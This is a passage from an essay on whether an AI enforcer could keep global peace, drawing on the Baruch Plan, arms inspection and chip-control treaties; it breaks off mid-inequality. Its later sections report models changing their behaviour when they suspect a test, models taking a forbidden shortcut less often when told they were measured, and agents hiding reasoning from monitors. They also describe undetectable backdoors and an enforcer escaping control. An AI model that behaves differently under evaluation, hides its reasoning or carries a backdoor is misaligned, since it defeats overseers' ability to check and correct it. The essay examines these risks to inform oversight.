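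A force with loyal soldiers can still fail if its command is divided. Schelling left open who would lead the force politically, and wondered in a footnote whether distrustful politicians might appoint generals who commanded on alternate days, as Rome did during Hannibal's invasion. At Cannae in 216 BC, according to ancient accounts, one consul wanted to avoid battle on open ground, but the other gave battle when his day came. The Roman soldiers were loyal and far outnumbered Hannibal's, but he destroyed their army.

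A Soviet writer whom Geib quotes argued in 1961 that a world army created before countries disarmed would have to be stronger than both superpowers, which would be militarism on a new scale. Otherwise, it could act only against small countries. Using better soldiers or robots would not solve this political problem.

Machines would help most by making up for a shortage of soldiers. An enforcer that could build four million robots would not need four million recruits, and the robots would not get tired of occupying a foreign city. The size of the force would then depend on who owned the robot factories.

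### The international air police

Between the world wars, many people already expected a machine, the bomber, to keep the peace with few men. A few thousand airmen could reach an aggressor within hours, without an army having to cross anyone's territory. Britain seemed to have shown in Iraq that the method worked. The Royal Air Force took over the country's defence in 1922, and the British government withdrew most of its infantry. Chesterman points out that proposals to keep world order from the air drew on such imperial experience.

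In February 1932, at the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva, the French war minister André Tardieu proposed that countries make their most powerful bombers available to the League of Nations. Airliners could carry bombs, so he also wanted international control of civil aviation. The Welsh politician David Davies founded the New Commonwealth Society that year to campaign for an international police force. H. G. Wells helped popularise the idea in his 1933 novel *The Shape of Things to Come*.

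The generals of 1947 would have recognised the reasons these plans failed. Chesterman explains that many of the proposed global forces were really national forces, often the proposer's own, under an international flag. In 1933 *The Economist* called the case for internationalising aviation "overwhelming" but was wary of French ambitions. Britain wanted to keep the right to bomb rebels in remote parts of its empire. Germany demanded equal rights to arm and walked out of the disarmament conference in October 1933.

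The idea revived during the Second World War. The Soviet delegation raised it in 1944 at the Dumbarton Oaks conference, where the great powers drafted the UN's structure, but the powers settled on national contingents. The air units in Article 45 of the UN Charter are a remnant of the proposal. The war also cast doubt on the military theory behind it. Allied bombing killed hundreds of thousands of German civilians, yet Germany surrendered only after armies had overrun it. Each bomber also needed a runway, fuel and many people on the ground.

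Nobody knows whether an air police would have worked, because no government ever gave up its bombers to one. While bombers still looked almost unbeatable, governments argued much less about the pilots' loyalty than about whose aircraft would fly and who would control the airlines.

### What an AI enforcer would need from states

Unless it had a backdoor, an AI enforcer would end divided loyalty, governments' fear of casualties, and the wait for countries to send troops. That would make smaller operations, like the one Rwanda needed, much easier almost everywhere.

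The enforcer would still need chips, electricity, factories, spare parts and somewhere to keep its machines. Nearly all of these would be on some state's territory. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that require those machines. A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city.

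The dispute over contributions could therefore return. Suppose the United States and China made comparable contributions, with the United States supplying the chips and data centres and China building the robots. A modern Gromyko would object that supplying the enforcer's computers gave the United States an advantage. Equal contributions would avoid this objection, but they would limit the enforcer's advanced chips to what the weaker supplier could match. Geib reports that scholars disagree about whether the Soviet Union proposed equality in 1947 partly to keep the force small, but equality would keep an AI enforcer small whatever the intention behind it.

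The location of the data centres would cause similar trouble. If each founder kept part of the system at home, as the Soviet Union wanted to do with its troops, each could seize or switch off its own part in a crisis. If the centres were abroad, the host countries would have that power.

Host countries have expelled human forces. In May 1967, for example, Egypt told UN peacekeepers to leave the Sinai, where they had stood between Egypt and Israel for a decade. The secretary-general, U Thant, agreed, and war broke out less than three weeks later. India and Yugoslavia had also decided to withdraw their contingents. A force of machines would have no national contingents to lose, but a host could still order it out unless it had the right to stay against the host's wishes. That right is very close to what the Soviet Union refused to grant in 1947.

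Refusing passage is less effective. In 1986 France and Spain would not let American bombers cross their airspace to attack Libya, so the aircraft flew around them from Britain and attacked anyway. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and the United States invaded from Kuwait. A machine force could get around more of these refusals, because satellites may pass over any country and uncrewed ships could wait on the high seas for months. Passage is therefore the part of this dependence that an AI enforcer would reduce most.

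### Whether suppliers could replace soldiers who refuse

Soldiers have sometimes brought down a tyrant by refusing to fire. If an AI enforcer depended on states for chips and electricity, states might be able to stop it by withholding them. The Suez crisis shows that withholding outside support can halt a loyal and successful army. In November 1956, British and French troops were advancing along the canal when Britain accepted a ceasefire, largely because the United States would not support the falling pound.

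A boycott of an AI enforcer would probably take much longer to work than the four days in which Marcos lost power in the Philippines. Suppose the enforcer loses a fifth of its machines each year to wear and accidents, and needs half its original strength to defeat the most powerful state. If all deliveries stopped, it would have 80% of its machines after one year, 64% after two and 51% after three, so the boycott would take a little over three years to succeed. Cutting off electricity would be faster, but a sensible designer would give the enforcer generators and spread its computers over many countries.

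A boycott is also much less precise than a soldier's refusal. A soldier can refuse to shoot at a crowd and still guard the border, whereas a shortage of chips would weaken the enforcer against aggressors as well as against the people it was mistreating. A government planning a war could organise a boycott to weaken the enforcer.

An AI enforcer would also reduce the number of people with the power to refuse, from hundreds of thousands of ordinary soldiers who each had a small share of it to a few governments and companies, one of which might be the tyrant's accomplice. The generals of 1947 agreed that a small country with no troops to spare could contribute "facilities and other assistance" instead, so almost every member would have had something to withhold. Most countries would have no such leverage over an AI enforcer, because an advanced chip factory could find another supplier for anything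 those countries make.

Even this limited power would last only while the enforcer was unable or unwilling to take what it needed. A corrigible enforcer would accept a boycott and slowly run down, but one that had escaped control might seize the factories, and disarmed states could do little to stop it. Clark and Sohn wanted the UN to have its own arms factories so that no member could cut off supplies to the UN's army. Having its own factories would make an AI enforcer more reliable in a war, but also harder to stop if it went wrong.

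The founders could aim for something in between by spreading chip production over, say, ten countries, with enough spare capacity that the enforcer could survive losing any three of them but not six. No single state could then disable it, but a large group could. A leading chip factory costs about $20 billion, so ten would cost roughly $200 billion, less than a tenth of what the world spent on its armed forces in 2024. Persuading Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States to share the knowledge that makes others depend on them would be harder than raising the money.

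## Whether violations can be detected and the AI itself can be checked

An enforcer would need to know where to send its robots, however many it had. Arms inspectors have struggled to find violations since 1946, and AI could make much of their work easier. But states would also have to inspect the enforcer itself, and as of late 2026, nobody knows how to do that reliably.

### What inspectors could not see

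The Acheson-Lilienthal panel proposed that an international agency run the dangerous atomic operations itself. Inspectors would then not have had to work out what the owners of a national plant intended. Nations could do safer work under licence, including running small research reactors and making radioactive isotopes for medicine. If a government built its own enrichment plant, that would be a violation whatever the plant's stated purpose. A government could still seize the agency's plants on its territory, but everyone would notice, and the other members would have time to respond.

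Nations kept their plants, and in 1957 they set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect nuclear activity. The agency's experience in Iraq supports the panel's view. During the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited the reactors and fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found them in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret enrichment programme in other buildings at the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA sought wider access and began sampling dust, which can contain traces of enriched uranium.

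In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that inspectors should watch each side destroy weapons. The Americans also wanted inspectors to confirm that the weapons each side kept did not exceed the agreed number. The Soviet Union refused, and the negotiators left this requirement out of their joint statement. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, recorded the disagreement in a letter to Valerian Zorin, the Soviet negotiator. Zorin replied that such inspection would amount to "legalized espionage".

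Arithmetic supports the American position. Suppose a country declares 1,000 missiles and destroys 300 while inspectors watch. If it really had 1,200, it still has 900 instead of the 700 its rivals expect, and the inspectors have no way to tell.

But the Soviet Union had a lot to lose from inspections. The day after McCloy's letter, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles, far fewer than their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had implied. Inspectors who counted the missiles they kept would have confirmed this weakness and shown American planners where to target them.

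Sohn suggested a compromise, which the United States included in its treaty proposal of April 1962. Each side would divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons were in each. The other side would then choose a zone to inspect, and the rest would stay closed until later. If a country hid missiles in three of its ten zones, inspectors would have a 30% chance of discovering some after one choice and a 71% chance after three. The Soviet Union did not accept this either, but checking a claim while revealing as little as possible has since become much more practical.

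### What AI could add

A lot of useful evidence is visible from outside a country. In 2021 the researcher Decker Eveleth found 119 apparent missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, China, by looking through commercial satellite images. An AI system could search the whole planet this way every day.

Other sensors can detect what cameras miss. An international network of about 300 stations uses seismic waves, sound and airborne radioactivity to detect nuclear tests. It detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although the explosion was smaller than a kiloton and many of the stations were unfinished. Most signals come from earthquakes and other sources that aren't nuclear tests, so computers sort them before human analysts check the results. Stuart Russell, whose drone example Torres borrowed, helped develop software that finds many events the network's older program missed.

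Trade records could reveal a weapons programme before it builds anything large. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Libya through companies in several countries. Many of the orders looked like ordinary precision engineering. An AI system with access to customs data could detect that a dozen unrelated firms were together buying the parts of a centrifuge, and could compare those purchases with satellite images and power consumption. Governments already use each of these sources, but no international authority has a system that analyses all of them continuously.

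Some violations would leave little for an AI enforcer to find. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and hid much of it in an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. More satellite images would probably not have resolved those suspicions, because fermenters used to make vaccines look like those used to grow anthrax.

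Somebody therefore has to go inside, which brings back Zorin's complaint about espionage. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a partial answer in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). An inspector needs to find out whether an object is a real warhead without learning its design. The host country secretly loads a set of detectors with the opposite of the pattern that neutrons make after passing through a real warhead. The inspector then fires neutrons through the object. If it is genuine, the two patterns cancel out and the detectors show a uniform result, which a fake probably wouldn't produce. The inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on the object and which on a warhead already known to be real, so the host risks being caught if it loads some of them dishonestly. Physicists have since demonstrated the principle with metal cubes in place of warheads.

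An AI inspector could extend this to a whole factory. One reader of the night-watchman essay suggested such an inspector, which would release only its report on weapons. Both governments would examine its software, then seal it in a computer at the site, where it would read the records and watch the camera footage. This is still a proposal, and better engineering would not remove one weakness. If the inspector reports a violation and the host denies it, other governments have nothing to examine. They must either accept the inspector's report or ask for the evidence, which the host wanted to keep secret.

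The closest working technology applies to AI models themselves. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that this model produced a given answer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) explains that the proof does not disclose the model's weights, the closely guarded numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check whether companies are obeying limits on the pace of AI development.

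The main drawback is the extra computation. A proof adds 70 to 95 times the normal amount, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Inspectors could reduce this by sampling. If they demanded a proof for one randomly chosen answer in a thousand, the proofs would add less than 10% to the normal computation.

### Treating AI chips like uranium

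An enforcer would also have to find anyone secretly building a rival AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Like the panel of 1946, they looked for a scarce physical ingredient that inspectors could control. They chose the chips that train the most capable AI systems, because very few factories make them, while software is easy to copy and hide.

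Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that both American and Chinese inspectors would have to give it on site. Developers would hand over their code and let inspectors examine the training data under supervision. The inspectors could check the model partway through and pause the run if they found something alarming.

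The two kinds of limit work together. An H100 can do roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² calculations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a minor model unnoticed, but training a prohibited one would take years.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the same hidden cluster could do it in about five months. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) recommend that experts regularly revise the limits. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more efficient training. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so inspectors could interview many of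 them.

Few of the pieces exist in the form the treaty would need.

| Task | Proposed method | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Find chips already sold | Sales records, power use, intelligence and whistleblowers | States use these methods for other purposes |
| Track new chips | Monitoring at the few factories that make them | National export controls, but no global register |
| Check what chips are doing | Inspectors with physical access | A well-tested practice at nuclear sites, but not under any AI treaty |
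| Stop prohibited training automatically | Tamper-resistant limits built into chips | Research proposals |
| Detect prohibited research | Interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers | Experience from nuclear and chemical weapons |

Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that mechanisms requiring hardware changes are the furthest from ready. The draft treaty would therefore start with people in data centres. It must also deal with chips companies bought before monitoring began. This is a milder form of Sohn's problem of inspecting the past, because chips wear out and become obsolete within years, whereas plutonium from 1961 still works.

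Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but that further AI progress would make it less effective. They also acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

Short-notice "challenge" inspections show why politics matters even when the technology works. MIRI's draft takes its rules for them from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has allowed them since 1997, but no member has ever requested one. A government that demands an inspection risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a similar demand in return. An AI enforcer could request inspections by a fixed rule and spare governments that decision. Under the draft, however, a council that acts by consensus would have to approve each inspection, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. To compensate, both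 countries would continue to watch each other with their own intelligence services.

The treaty would prohibit a superintelligent enforcer as well as its rivals. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after certain conditions are met, such as years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that the methods work. *A night-watchman ASI* assumes researchers have roughly reached that point. If they haven't, the treaty would have to rely on human inspectors and less capable AI.

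### When most alarms are false

When violations are rare, even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an authority monitors 10,000 sites, 5 of which break the rules, and its AI system catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful sites. The system will usually catch all 5 violators, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,995 lawful sites, so only about 1 in 21 of its alarms will be correct.

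An enforcer that destroyed every site it flagged would therefore wreck about 100 lawful factories and laboratories to stop 5 violations. Catching more violators would hardly help, since there are only 5. For about half of its flags to be correct, the system could flag only 1 lawful site in 2,000.

Constant monitoring would falsely flag more sites if the errors varied from one scan to the next. After twelve monthly scans, about 11% of lawful sites, or more than 1,100, would have set off at least one false alarm. If the errors came from permanent features of a site, the same 100 sites would set off false alarms every time. The authority could learn to ignore those alarms, but then it would miss a real violation at any of those sites.

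A second test helps a lot when its errors are independent of the first's. If it is as accurate as the first and the authority applies it to the 105 flagged sites, about 5 true alarms and 1 false one remain. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, because sensors had recorded a seismic event and satellites had shown activity at the test site. Closer analysis of the seismic data put the event under the sea, well away from the site, and it was almost certainly an earthquake. A second test helps much less if the same feature misleads both. For example, a vaccine plant's purchase of large fermenters may make it look suspicious both from orbit and in trade records.

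Human inspectors could visit all 105 sites. The IAEA already makes roughly 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year, so the extra work would be manageable. Cases in which the authority thinks it cannot wait for inspectors are harder. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge the report. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. An automatic enforcer would have needed a design that treated such an unusual report as a possible false alarm, but the same design would also delay its response to a real attack that was unusual.

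False alarms also make states less willing to join. In the earlier example of two rivals, mutual disarmament was worth 3 to each and a continued arms race was worth 1. Suppose one of them has 100 lawful sites, each with a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged in a scan, and any alarm brings a penalty that cuts its payoff to 0. The chance that a scan flags none of its sites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so honest disarmament would be worth 1.1 on average, barely more than the arms race. A harsh enforcer can deter cheating even with mediocre detection, but honest states have little reason to accept it unless false alarms are extremely rare.

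### Checking the enforcer's goals

An AI enforcer that missed one secret laboratory would have failed once, but one with a backdoor could miss every laboratory belonging to one country or turn its weapons on everyone else. Before disarming, each founder would therefore want proof that the system had the agreed goals.

*A night-watchman ASI* proposes to win the powers' trust in the process by first writing a specification of the watchman's duties and then training the AI openly. The essay leaves open whether full trust is too much to expect. It considers a result about half as good realistic, with the powers trusting the process mostly but not entirely.

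Agreeing on a specification for the AI would be easier than building a system that follows it. Lawyers have centuries of experience with agreeing on texts, and governments could read the specification themselves, but engineers don't write goals into a modern AI system line by line. Scher and colleagues explain that training adjusts hundreds of billions of weights or more, and that nobody can set those weights by hand to give a system a particular goal. Two systems trained on the same specification could behave identically in every test but differently in a real war.

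Transparent training could still rule out many kinds of cheating. Under rules like those in MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors could watch the enforcer's whole training run, compare the data with what the founders had approved, and keep copies of the model from each stage. They could later use proofs like FlashProve's to confirm that the system in use was the one they had watched being trained. The proofs could not show that its goals were good, because a model with a backdoor would produce equally valid ones.

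Inspectors would need to be present from the start of the AI's development, because testing a finished system from an untrusted maker cannot establish that it has no backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody could find in any practical amount of time by testing the model's answers. For some simple kinds of model, even an inspector who could read every weight would not find it. The proof does not show that real AI systems contain such backdoors.

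Watching the training is also no guarantee if the tools can't be trusted. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, could add a backdoor to other programs without leaving any sign in their source code. The founders would have to check the software and chips they used to train the enforcer, including those made by each other's companies. The enforcer would keep improving itself, so they would have to repeat the check for each new version.

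Giving inspectors access to the AI would raise a modern form of the 1961 dispute. A thorough inspection requires the AI's weights, but anyone with a copy could run the system for their own purposes or study it for weaknesses. The founders might let their experts examine the weights only inside a shared, sealed facility. Each government would then depend on the facility's security and would worry about what the other's experts remembered when they left.

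### Systems that suspect a test

The founders would want to test the enforcer's behavior even if its maker were trustworthy. They could simulate a Russian army massing on the Polish border, or a president ordering the enforcer to arrest political opponents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, already uses this approach on a smaller scale. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave AI models simulated jobs as research assistants in an AI company and checked whether the models tried to sabotage safety research. They also studied whether the models could tell a test from real use.

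That ability is now a serious problem for testing. In December 2026 AISI reported on Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In 96% of runs in one set of pre-release tests, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study. The suspicion was correct and isn't evidence of bad intentions, since a sensible person would also notice an unrealistic exam. But when a system behaves well while suspecting a test, that is weaker evidence of how it will behave when it believes the situation is real.

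How much weaker depends on whether suspicion changes what a model does. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's own audit found signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% or less for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a model that became slightly more polite during tests would raise the figure just as one that hid dangerous plans would.

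A small experiment suggests that telling a model its behaviour is being measured can greatly change what it does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave a closely related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions added that the task was measuring its behaviour. The same addition made almost no difference to the previous version. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one artificial task, so the exact numbers matter less than the contrast between the two versions.

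Another invented example applies this to an enforcer. Suppose that one candidate system in ten is faulty because it has a hidden goal, and that sound systems always pass the tests. If the tests catch 99% of the faulty systems, only about 1 in 900 of those that pass is faulty. If faulty systems usually recognise the tests and behave well, so that the tests catch only 10% of them, 1 in 11 of those that pass is faulty. The founders would have learned almost nothing, and running the same tests many more times would not help.

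The founders could try to make tests so realistic and frequent that the enforcer never knew whether an order was genuine. This should work fairly well for routine tasks such as checking a shipment. It would work worst in the situation that matters most, when the enforcer has every weapon and the founders have none, because they cannot fake that convincingly. A system that often suspected tests might also mistake a real invasion for a simulation and treat the lives at stake as imaginary.

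AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, covers oversight through testing before release, monitoring during use and investigation after something goes wrong. Monitors often read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but this written reasoning has become less informative. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that its AI agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching.

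*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when the behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Today's systems would probably need a lot of reasoning to prepare to seize power over the whole world, but a superintelligence might not.

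### Reading an AI system from the inside

If inspectors can't rely on a system's behaviour and written reasoning, they could examine its internal workings, an approach researchers call interpretability. For years Anthropic's interpretability team wanted to break a neural network down into understandable parts and explain how they work together. With a full explanation, the founders could in principle learn the enforcer's goals.

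In December 2026 the team announced that it had moved away from this aim. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of how a model works has been difficult to produce, but translating parts of its internal activity into ordinary language has gone better. Anthropic now uses tools that do this in monitors for its own systems, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

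*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. One AI system turns the list into a short text, and another tries to recover the original numbers from that text alone. Researchers train the two together, rewarding them when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the text has to carry information about the model's state.

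Anthropic has already used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In another trial, AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned did better with the tool than without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. This is encouraging for a government that receives an enforcer from a rival and doubts that it has seen all the training data.

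An enforcer would be much harder to check. The tool's training rewards a text for letting the other system recover the numbers, and does not directly reward it for being true or understandable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Both parts of the tool begin as copies of the model they examine. If the model had a hidden loyalty, the copies might share it, so each founder would also want an independently built tool. Finding a flaw that researchers planted for a trial is also easier than showing that no flaw exists. A government could reasonably withdraw a system after one alarming result, but finding nothing would not make it safe for the government to give up its army.

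Judging by the evidence as of late 2026, the founders could agree on a specification and watch the training, but could not confirm that the resulting system had the specified goals. How much this matters depends on what the system is allowed to do. A monitoring system that only raises alarms needs far less trust than one with weapons, because people can check the alarms.

The founders could use this difference to limit the harm from a backdoor. Suppose the United States and China each built a monitoring system as accurate as the one in the example of 10,000 sites, with independent errors. If the authority responded only when both systems raised an alarm, it would face about 5 true alarms and 1 false one. But either country could use a backdoor in its own system to hide its violations, which would give it a secret veto. If one alarm were enough, neither country could hide anything that the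 other's system detected, but there would be about 200 false alarms. The authority could send inspectors after any alarm and use force only against violations they confirmed, but it would have to make about 200 unnecessary visits and would again depend on governments to let the inspectors in.

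## Whether the great powers would consent or be bypassed

A government that cannot confirm what an AI enforcer will do can protect itself by demanding the right to stop it. The great powers demanded that right over the UN in 1945, and they would probably want something similar before accepting a much stronger authority.

### Why the great powers have a veto

The Security Council can order the use of force only if nine of its fifteen members vote for it and none of the five permanent members votes against. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed that a great power should abstain from Council votes on settling its own disputes peacefully, but could always veto force. Smaller countries resisted this at the San Francisco conference that spring. Tom Connally, an American senator and delegate, told them they could report at home that they had defeated the veto, but would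 also have to report that they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his own copy.

Connally argued that the great powers would not join without a veto. He knew the American Senate, which had kept the United States out of the League and which approved the Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. The Soviet Union needed the veto even more, because it could expect to lose most votes. The veto also kept the Council from ordering a war that nobody wanted to fight. A resolution to use force against the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant a third world war, however many countries supported it.

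The League of Nations had already come close to testing this. Under its Covenant, a country could not block an Assembly report on its own dispute by voting against it. In February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report against Japan's seizure of Manchuria by 42 votes to 1, with only Japan opposed, and a month later Japan announced that it was leaving. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which have vetoes, have all stayed in the UN, even during long periods when most other countries opposed them. But a veto may not be enough to bring a great power in, since the United States stayed out of the League even though most League decisions required unanimity.

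Japan could leave the League of Nations because the League had no means of stopping it. An AI enforcer strong enough to restrain a great power could also stop it from leaving, so a government would have to be much more confident in the enforcer before joining.

### The Baruch Plan

The most serious attempt to create an authority without a veto came a year after the San Francisco conference. In December 1945 Stalin agreed that the UN should have an Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it the next month. Its members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council plus Canada, and only the United States had atomic bombs.

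The American proposal grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for an international atomic agency. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the agency would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country could seize many more than its rivals if the agency collapsed.

President Harry Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote parts of the plan, leaving more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted violators to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no permanent member could veto, possibly including atomic attack.

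The order of events caused at least as much trouble as the punishment. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources and end with the United States giving up its bombs. If the Americans changed their minds halfway, they would still have their bombs and would know where the Soviet Union's uranium was. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, saw the same problem at the time. He thought the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and the plan required it to give up both at the start. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs during most of the process.

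Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946, and Gromyko replied five days later with a Soviet plan that put disarmament first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would still apply. Two UN committees would organise the sharing of scientific information and check that countries kept the agreement. Since only the United States had bombs to destroy, it would have disarmed first and then relied on Soviet courts to punish any violations there.

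Both programmes continued during the talks. On 1 July the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, surprised American officials by attacking both the plan and Baruch personally in the General Assembly. By then, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the abstentions were understood as a veto. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads.

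### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. Any fixed order of steps would have favoured one side. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a mortal danger to the Soviets. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to trade it away. After August 1945, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

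So better diplomacy probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, roughly equal American and Soviet forces, or leaders who were much more afraid of an arms race. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know far more about American decisions than Soviet ones.

Soviet officials had another reason to distrust an international agency. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised their delegation, expected any such agency to be American in practice. One of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) attributes the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan to fear of permanent American dominance. It contrasts the plan with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which the superpowers supported in the 1960s once each could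 destroy the other. The United States and China have not reached a comparable balance in AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

An AI enforcer could destroy two arsenals in matching steps, but in 1946 the United States would have been giving up bombs and the Soviet Union information about its uranium mines. A country cannot take back that information once it has shared it, and there is no obvious number of bombs that equals it. A deal between a country with a large lead in AI and one that is catching up would raise the same difficulty.

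Supporters of a world authority can also take some encouragement from this history. Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that the talks got as far as they did. The United States, which alone had the most powerful weapon in history, officially proposed to give it up, and some of the proposal's supporters were hard-headed defenders of American power. But much of that support was shallow, and it came after a terrible war and the destruction of two cities. The dangers of a new technology may not be so visible before governments have to decide.

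### Refusing to join and blocking action

A great power can refuse to join an authority or, if it joins, may be able to block particular actions. Baruch tried to remove the power to block actions, but met a refusal to join.

Wallace, Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch was wrong to focus on the veto over punishment, which they argued hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided, and if they didn't want a war, abolishing the veto would not make them fight. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

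This argument was convincing in 1946, but it would fail for an AI enforcer, because machines would carry out punishment whether or not other governments were willing to fight. A state that gave up its veto would therefore lose a real ability to stop force against itself. The enforcer could act without a vote in each case, which would end the paralysis that the veto causes in the Security Council. But that would also give a great power more reason to refuse to join than Stalin had.

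The founders could exempt themselves with a veto, as the UN's founders did. The enforcer could then stop a massacre in a country with no powerful allies, but not a war between the United States and China, which is the war most worth preventing. Alternatively, the founders could keep the veto for the first ten years and let it lapse after the enforcer had shown that it worked. Governments might accept this more easily, although each would have to decide at the start whether it would really give up the veto when the ten years ended.

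Only a few countries could make the authority useless by refusing to join. The enforcer could still work without Norway, but the United States or China could withhold essential supplies or build a rival system. Consent therefore depends mainly on how the strongest states see their own interests.

### How much risk a state would accept

An invented example shows what such a state has to weigh. Suppose that over the next thirty years it faces a 10% chance of a major war without the enforcer and a 1% chance with it. The war would cost the state 100 units, so joining saves it 9 on average. It values its freedom to use force at 3. There is also some chance, q, that somebody captures the enforcer or that the enforcer turns out to be misaligned, and this would cost the state 200. It joins only if

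9 > 3 + 200q,

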